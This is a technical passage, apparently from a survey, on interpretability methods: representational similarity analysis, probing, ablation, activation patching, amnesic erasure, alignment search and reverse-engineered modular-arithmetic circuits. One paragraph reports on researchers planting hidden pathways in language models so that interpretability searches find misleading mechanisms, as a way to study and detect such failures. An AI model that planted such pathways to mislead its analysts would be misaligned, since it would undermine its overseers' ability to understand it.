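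Suppose a layer encodes an easy feature as 0 or 3 and a parity as 0 or 1. The squared distance between two inputs is 9 if the easy feature differs, plus 1 if the parity differs. If two networks compute the same parity but encode unrelated easy features, their squared distances over many random inputs have a correlation of 1/82, or about 0.01. The correlation is 81/82, or about 0.99, for two networks with the same easy feature but unrelated parities. Using RSA to judge which networks compute the same parity would therefore give the wrong answer for both pairs.

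Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a more general result for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by a matrix W₁ to get the activation and then by W₂ to get the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the activations and the distances between them, but the output stays the same for every input because the two changes cancel. As an illustration, they found a network that solved its task perfectly while its activations for the items formed the outline of an elephant.

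We can distort the circle of remainders in the same way. If we stretch it tenfold in one direction and have the next layer divide by ten in that direction, the network gives exactly the same answers. But the stretched layer's match with the circle's distances falls from 1.00 to 0.42, close to the 0.40 of a layer that encodes only magnitude.

Braun and colleagues show that this freedom has limits. If the total size of the weights is as small as possible, the data completely determine the distances. Robustness to noise in the parameters also restricts the network to arrangements that reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the input and good generalisation do not. Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so real networks may have less of this freedom. But a network that generalises well can still have distances that don't resemble the structure of its task,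 so a low RSA score is weak evidence of a shortcut.

Representational similarity analysis can also depend on which positions around a circle the units prefer. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that together encode a position on a ring, with preferred positions a quarter turn apart. If the preferred positions coincide with the four test inputs, each input activates one neuron, and all the activations are equally far apart. If all the preferred positions shift by an eighth of a circle, each input activates two neurons, and neighbouring inputs produce activations that are closer together than those of opposite inputs. The distances between activations therefore reflect the ring only in the second case. In both cases, a linear readout recovers the position perfectly, and any downstream task that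 treats all positions alike can be done equally well.

Distances may also fail to show whether the ring closes. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, compares a figure of eight that crosses itself with one whose strands pass close by without touching, and their dissimilarity matrices are nearly the same. For remainders, the equivalent would be a circle with a small gap between 4 and 0. To address this, Lin sets small distances to zero and large ones to a fixed maximum, which emphasises which inputs are neighbours.

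### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

These dissociations would matter less in practice if networks that solve the same task usually had the same internal arrangement. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the harder a task is for a network of a given size, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

Their theorems distinguish two kinds of agreement. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. The main result is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, the units that the task really uses must be strongly aligned at the earlier one. The reason is the simple function that each unit applies, such as replacing negative values with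 zero. This function puts a kink in the response at the point where that unit crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the kink or move it to another unit. The theorem gives a lower bound:

share of units that match ≥ (units the task requires in that layer) / (units the layer has)

A second set of theorems shows that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back to all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure for comparing networks then matters little and that convergence is probably inevitable.

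The bound is strong only when the network has few units to spare. If a task needs 90 of a layer's 100 units, at least 90% must match, but if it needs 10 of 1,000, the bound is 1%. Addition modulo 5 is easy, and researchers usually train networks on it with many more units than it needs, so the bound is weak there.

Strong alignment doesn't guarantee a high RSA score either. For units that replace negative values with zero, the theorem allows each matched unit's scale to differ between the two networks. Unequal scales change the distances, as they did for the stretched circle. Scales must be equal only for softplus, a smoother function that the theorems also cover.

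Measurements on trained networks show partial convergence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found an average RSA score of 0.48 between language models on a broad set of sentences, and 0.33 within groups of sentences with the same syntactic properties. Agreement dropped sharply among sentences that the models place close together. The models' representations therefore match better in the broad layout of language than in fine distinctions, which a structural variable may well depend on.

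Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that RSA does not show which features a network uses to solve its task. For each pair of categories, such as cats and dogs, they find the direction in the activations that best separates the two, record each picture's position along it, and correlate these positions between two networks or brains. Variation in other directions, such as that caused by the easy feature in the parity example, no longer dominates the score.

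In recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, the correlation between the animals was about 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on photographs averaged 0.29, and the more accurate networks were less similar to the monkeys (r = −0.70). Simple convergence predicts the opposite, but the result doesn't contradict the theorems, because nothing shows that these networks are minimal or that classifying photographs is hard enough in the required sense. The measure is also limited because it uses the direction that best separates the categories, and the network's later layers may use a different one.

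## Interventions that test whether decoded information is used

Probes and RSA read a network's activations without changing them, so they can't show whether the network uses the information they find. Interventions can test this.

### Ablation, patching and erasure

Ablation removes or blocks part of the computation, for example by setting a neuron to zero or preventing attention from one token to another. If accuracy drops, the network apparently needed that part, assuming the drop comes from the missing information and not from the unusual activations that later layers now receive. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may still normally use the part, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

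Activation patching replaces the activations of one part of a network with those the same part had on another input, called the donor. It removes no activations, and the researcher can predict the new answer from the donor. The method assumes that later layers process the mixture of two inputs as they would a real input.

Amnesic probing uses probes to find the activation directions from which a variable can be decoded, removes those directions, and runs the rest of the network. It assumes that the removal deletes the whole variable and nothing else.

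Modulo 5, both 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 equal 2. If part of a network holds only the remainder, patching its activations for 1 + 1 into its run on 3 + 4 should change nothing. Patching in the activations for 2 + 2 should change the answer to 4. The table shows what patching would do to the answer to 3 + 4 in four made-up networks.

| What the patched part holds | Answer before patching | Donor (1, 1) | Donor (2, 2) |
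|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder, which later layers use | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The remainder, which later layers ignore | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The plain sum, in a network that never wraps | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first number | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The donor (1, 1) exposes the network that never wraps, but only a donor with a different remainder can show whether a network uses the remainder or ignores it. If later layers wrap the sum correctly, even both donors together can't show whether a layer holds the remainder or the plain sum, because the answers are the same as in the first row. The probe trained without the pairs that sum to 6 can distinguish the two. Researchers have run similar tests by patching a network that plays tic-tac-toe and by editing the board represented inside a network that plays Othello.

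### Extracting a digit in another base

*Represented Is Not Computed* used probes, ablation and patching on the same networks. The task is to write a number N in base B and report the digit at position D, counting from 0 on the right:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. For example, 123 in base 5 is 443, because 123 = 4 × 25 + 4 × 5 + 3. For the middle digit (D = 1), dividing 123 by 5¹ gives 24.6, which rounds down to 24, and the remainder when 24 is divided by 5 is 4.

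The study trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points, on numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. On pairs of N and B absent from training, they gave the right digit 99.83% of the time on average. Linear probes then found every step of the formula.

| Step | Best R² | Where | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D token, layer 0 | 0.25 |
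| N / B^D | 0.96 | D token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | D token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The digit | 0.94 | Output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The steps appear in the order expected if the network computed the power, then the quotient, then the answer. But untrained copies of the networks already gave high scores for the intermediate steps. At the D token, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D, but at most 33% for the quotients.

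If the network followed the formula, the output positions would presumably read the quotient from the D token, where it is easiest to decode. To test this, the researchers blocked the output positions from reading the D token at different layers.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The output depends most on what it reads at layer 1, when the D token has only been through layer 0. The quotient is easiest to decode later, after layer 2. This is only weak evidence that the output uses something simpler than the quotient, because the quotient is also fairly decodable early on.

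Patching gave a much clearer answer. At every layer, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read from it in a donor prompt, and left the D token's own activations unchanged. Each original prompt had three donors, one differing from it in N, one in B and one in D. Suppose the original prompt asks for the middle digit of 123 in base 5, which is 4, and the donor asks for the middle digit of 111, which is 2. If the output positions read the quotient from the D token, the donor's quotient, 22, would replace the original 24, and the answer would change to 2.

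| Donor differs in | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions get D from the D token, and nothing that depends on N or B affects the answer by that route. When the donor differed in D, patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.6% of the time. An unnatural internal state is unlikely to explain these results, because it would tend to cause errors, whereas the networks' answers either stayed exactly the same or almost always matched the donor's exactly.

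The quotient could still form elsewhere before it reaches the output, so the researchers searched for a circuit. Starting from the output positions, they blocked each attention connection in turn and kept those whose removal lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. They then repeated the search from the tokens at the other end of those connections. The circuits contained 28% of the possible connections between token positions, and accuracy was still 93.4% with all the others blocked. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. In these circuits, N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes. The thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, but in 27 runs with other thresholds, the N and B routes connected before the output only three times.

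The study concludes only that the route from the D token to the output doesn't carry the decoded steps. Nobody has worked out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the networks might compute the quotient there. The result isn't evidence of a shortcut, since the networks were almost always right on unseen pairs.

The paper suggests that a network might hold quotients it doesn't pass on because a transformer uses the same weights at every token position. Weights that help at the output positions might then produce similar quantities at the D token as a by-product.

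### Deleting a variable is harder than it looks

A popular test of whether a network needs a variable is to fit a probe for it, delete the direction the probe uses, and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked whether this deletes the variable by fitting a new probe afterwards. The experiment used 60 small networks of five designs, trained on three tasks: computing the running parity of a binary string, the running product in S₃ (the group of six ways to reorder three objects), and the nesting depth in a string of brackets. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the old one's.

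Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can get y from the second. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second. In both cases y is still in the layer, so neither result shows whether the network can do without y.

Amnesic probing handles this by repeating the deletion. It fits a probe, removes the directions the probe uses, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to the last layer of BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. Removing many directions hurts performance regardless of what information they hold, so as a control the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT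 predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

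BERT evidently used part of speech at this layer but not phrase boundaries, although a probe could find both. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because the erasure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure, though a sample of six could reveal only a very strong correlation.

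Elazar and colleagues added a control to check whether erasing a property also removed other information. They gave the later part of the network the correct label for the erased property and retrained that part. Accuracy recovered fully for every property in the table except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Jiang applied the same erasure to the small networks. The results for transformers were as follows, with losses as a share of the accuracy above chance:

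| Task | Chance | Refitted probe after erasure | Loss from erasure | Loss from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 66% | 95% | 0.1% |
| S₃ | 17% | 19% | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | 9% | 31% | 93% | 59% |

In these tasks the variable is the answer, and the transformers' results on parity and S₃ come from the last layer, which must contain it. Yet deleting a single direction had lowered the networks' performance on those tasks by at most 4.9%, which made the variable look unnecessary. We therefore learn more about the single-direction test from these near-zero losses than about the networks from the large losses. The erasure was also often incomplete. On parity, a refitted probe still scored 66% because the procedure stopped at 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions.

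One network trained on parity was a Mamba model, which processes its input step by step instead of using attention. After 23 directions were erased, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely above chance, but the network's accuracy did not drop, contrary to what the test assumes. The erasure only guarantees that linear probes fail, so the parity information may have survived in another form.

Repeated probing changes the activations in ways unrelated to the variable. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found two alternatives, mean projection and LEACE, to be more precise. Mean projection, the simpler one, removes only the directions along which the groups' average activations differ. For h = (y, y), the only such direction is the diagonal, and removing it leaves (0, 0) for both values of y in a single step.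 For the five remainders, there are at most four such directions.

### What drives a probe and what drives the output

Another way to connect a probe to behaviour is to test whether the parts of the network that produce the probe's score also produce the output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for two small language models. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders, trained substitutes that build an MLP's output from a few features in a large learned dictionary. They traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the score of the next token, then removed one group at a time. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

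| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those that drive only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that drive only the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those that drive both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

A model that quotes an insult in a harassment report might register the toxicity and then continue with a neutral word such as "removed", so the toxicity probe's score can come from parts of the model that don't affect that word. The clean split is partly a result of the design, because the experimenters had sorted the features by what they drive. The last row is more informative. Some features drive both the probe and the output, and for truthfulness they accounted for most of the probe's score. In the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that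 drive only the truthfulness probe did not change its score. The experiment also measured effects only on the next token, and toxicity that doesn't affect that token could still affect the rest of the reply.

### The expected answer for the wrong reason

Patching part of an activation can create a state that no input produces. Suppose a layer places the five remainders on a circle of radius 1, with remainder 0 at (1, 0) and remainder 1 at (0.31, 0.95). Patching the first coordinate from 0 into 1 gives (1, 0.95), which is off the circle, 1.38 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that exhaustively patching single coordinates produces activations outside the natural set for nearly every shape that set can have. They also found that three popular intervention methods produce activations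 outside the natural set.

The drift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three units whose total decides between two classes, A and B. Inputs of class A activate one of the first two units, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input turns it into an A, as intended. For one kind of B input, though, this change comes entirely from the third unit, which no real input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the experiment had found how the network recognises class A.

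The risk grows when a program searches for the part to patch, which is often necessary when a variable is spread across many numbers. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns an invertible map φ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable. The researcher takes these coordinates from the donor and the rest from the original input, then converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The program adjusts φ until the network's answers after such swaps match those of a proposed algorithm. This training favors any swap that produces the algorithm's answer, however the network arrives at it.

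Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they played no part in the models' normal computation. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful activation swaps found by a search worked mainly through the planted pathways. This held only when the pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from natural ones did not help identify these misleading swaps, and the two simplest distance measures did worse than chance on the same task.

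A better check forces the later units to stay within the ranges they have on real prompts and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. It worked well when single units had left their range, but poorly when only the combination of their values was unusual. Liu and Chen applied this check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one subject–verb agreement experiment where the search could not use the most obvious directions. The problem therefore looks rare in ordinary use, as far as this check can detect it.

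### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search originally allowed only maps that rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ makes every swap match the algorithm. The theorem needs a few conditions, which the paper considers mild:

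- the possible inputs are countable, as all texts are
- no two inputs give the same activation at any layer
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order

When every input has its own activation, a complicated enough φ can depend on exactly which two inputs went into a swap and send the result to whatever state gives the required answer. For addition modulo 5, φ would amount to a table of 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of question and donor, and we would learn nothing from it about how the network adds.

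The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. With a flexible nonlinear φ, the match was almost perfect even for Pythia models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all. Rotations gave a near-perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. The nonlinear maps also failed on names not used to fit them, so testing on new kinds of input is one way to catch false matches. The paper recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, but it offers no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

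A similar problem appears in older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. Many philosophers had hoped to block those arguments by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the theorem as an even stronger version of them.

Linear maps are safer, but they can mislead too, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed on two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry because the ones digits add up to 11. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry as a variable, patching in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map gave the expected answers.

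The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another that shifted the answer by 10 when the experimenters pushed the activations along it. Because the map tied them together, a swap along the first direction also pushed the activations along the second. The same method could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry does. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on this pair of directions, but as Jiang's refitted probes show, the carry could still be elsewhere in the layer, and the model could still use it.

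## Networks reverse-engineered on arithmetic and algebra

Probes, distances and interventions each test one variable or one part of a network. In full reverse engineering, researchers derive an algorithm from the network's parameters and check that it predicts the network's behavior. This is the strongest kind of evidence about whether a network learned general structure or a shortcut, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out where it will fail. The best-studied case is modular addition.

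### Grokking

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise their training examples first and learn to answer new questions much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. A researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

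That rise rules out a lookup table, since even a table that ignores the order of the two numbers would answer only about 30% of the held-out pairs. But test accuracy doesn't show what the network does instead, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm in the weights.

### Addition as rotation

They found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

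1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with two trigonometric identities, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the highest total.

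The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with frequency 1, so that each unit is a turn of 72°. The number 3 becomes (−0.81, −0.59) and the number 4 becomes (0.31, −0.95), with the cosine first. Step 2 gives

cos(w·7) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(w·7) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

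This is the direction of 144°, or two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. The table shows the scores from step 3, with frequency 2 for comparison.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The algorithm doesn't need to check whether a sum wraps around. Seven steps of 72° make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, so 7 and 2 are the same point on the circle. A network that adds this way can't make the mistakes of the network that never wraps.

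With a modulus of 5, either of two frequencies alone picks the right answer, but adding their waves raises the margin over the best wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5. Using several frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, because a single frequency always leaves some wrong answer only 0.0015 below the right one. Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that nearly matches one wave usually doesn't match the others. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

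### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to the table that turns each input number into its first activation. Only six frequencies had sizeable values, and later layers made significant use of only five of them. The weights that turn the MLP's neuron activations into answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the MLP's activations closely followed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). A sum of five waves explained 95% of the variation in the scores over all questions and candidate answers.

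Regular patterns can be by-products, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. The full network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
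| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the answer scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. The improvements in the table are tiny in absolute terms. More importantly, the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions and performs no worse without the rest. The erasure experiments showed that a probe's direction can fail this test, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

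### Training seen from the inside

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to follow it through training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

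| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, and the five frequencies played no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank sharply |

For about 8,000 epochs, the general algorithm was forming inside the network, but a tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that the network was just memorising. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive the switch to the general algorithm, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without a penalty of this kind.

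The measures are seriously limited as a warning system because the researchers could define them only after learning the five frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say that they can't predict when the jump will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention can do this because it scales what it copies from one token by a weight that may depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with all attention weights fixed at the same value, which prevents this kind of multiplication. Both reached perfect accuracy.

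They called the rotation algorithm the clock. The network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is near. For this it needs absolute values, which it can build from units that replace negative numbers with zero. The scores become

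|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is new and shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The table gives the right answer's score for three questions modulo 5 whose answer is 2.

| Algorithm | 1 + 1 | 3 + 4 | 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, one frequency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
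| Pizza, frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Pizza, frequency 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Pizza, both frequencies | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

A pair that is weak at one frequency is strong at the other. Zhong and colleagues saw the same kind of compensation in the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention still had 100% accuracy with three.

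The two networks could be distinguished by their scores but not by their answers alone. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. As the researchers let networks use more of the attention mechanism, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

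Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. By a strict threshold, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study left mostly unexplained. A full explanation of one network therefore doesn't automatically apply to another with the same accuracy. Whether a network uses a clock or a pizza matters little for telling structure from shortcut, since either can give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

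### Rival explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Its operation is to apply one reordering after another, and the order matters. The table of products has 14,400 entries. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of them and must predict the other 8,640, which are new combinations of reorderings it has already seen.

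Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

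In a network trained on S₅, the scores matched two representations, the sign and the standard representation. The sign is 1 for reorderings made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss by 70%. Networks with other random starting points learned other representations.

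In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way but reached a different conclusion. They examined the total each neuron computes before it replaces negative values with zero. Almost every neuron produced only a few distinct totals, and all the reorderings in a coset gave the same total. A coset is a set of reorderings that share some property, such as putting object 5 in position 1.

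One kind of neuron tests whether the product puts object 5 in position 1. The reordering applied first moves object 5 to some position i. The one applied second moves whatever is in some position j to position 1. The product therefore puts object 5 in position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron adds one number for each:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
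| Number added for j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero when the positions match and nonzero otherwise. The neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed covers those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each object and position, and together their results identify the product without matrix multiplication.

The same scores can fit both accounts, that the network multiplies matrices and that it runs position tests. Any quantity that depends only on where one object ends up is a constant plus a combination of entries of the standard representation. A network that runs position tests will therefore produce scores that match the standard representation, so the match could not show that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments on their circuit and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about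 an interpretation, even when the mathematics is this well understood.

### One algorithm or several?

In 2025, two related studies argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a template that covers both and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and the two cosets have one number in common.

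A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no such smaller moduli. The study found that neurons instead fire on approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together when counting around the circle in steps of a certain size. For example, when the network computes 3 + 4 modulo 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 0, 2 and 4. Only the correct answer, 2, gets a positive score from both.

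McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs few frequencies for modular addition, and that this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 0.4 below the right one. They also replaced the neurons in trained MLP networks of one to four layers with simple waves, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

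McCracken and colleagues say that clocks and pizzas could be two implementations of the same template. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the clock arises naturally at all. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and also analysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the first-layer neurons of a given frequency placed the questions on a flat disc, as in the pizza, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variation. Networks that received a and b as separate lists instead formed a doughnut shape, which gives the disc when flattened.

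The first layer looks the same in both kinds of network, but Zhong and colleagues found a difference at the output. They used a measure that is low when the right answer's score depends mostly on the difference between a and b. It was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. It therefore seems fairer to conclude that the two networks share a first step and a general strategy than that they are the same in every detail. That the template extends to other groups is still a conjecture. It fits the coset account of S₅, but McCracken and colleagues didn't test the groups in between. The theoretical paper *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats all groups together, but its networks train on every entry of the table, which leaves no new combinations to test.

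The wrong choice of coordinates can also make an algorithm look like a collection of unrelated tricks. Modular multiplication long seemed messier than addition because a Fourier transform of the network showed waves at every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers using the transform for addition. The right transform for multiplication first replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the power of a fixed number that equals it. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. In these coordinates, the network uses only a few frequencies and adds exponents on a circle.
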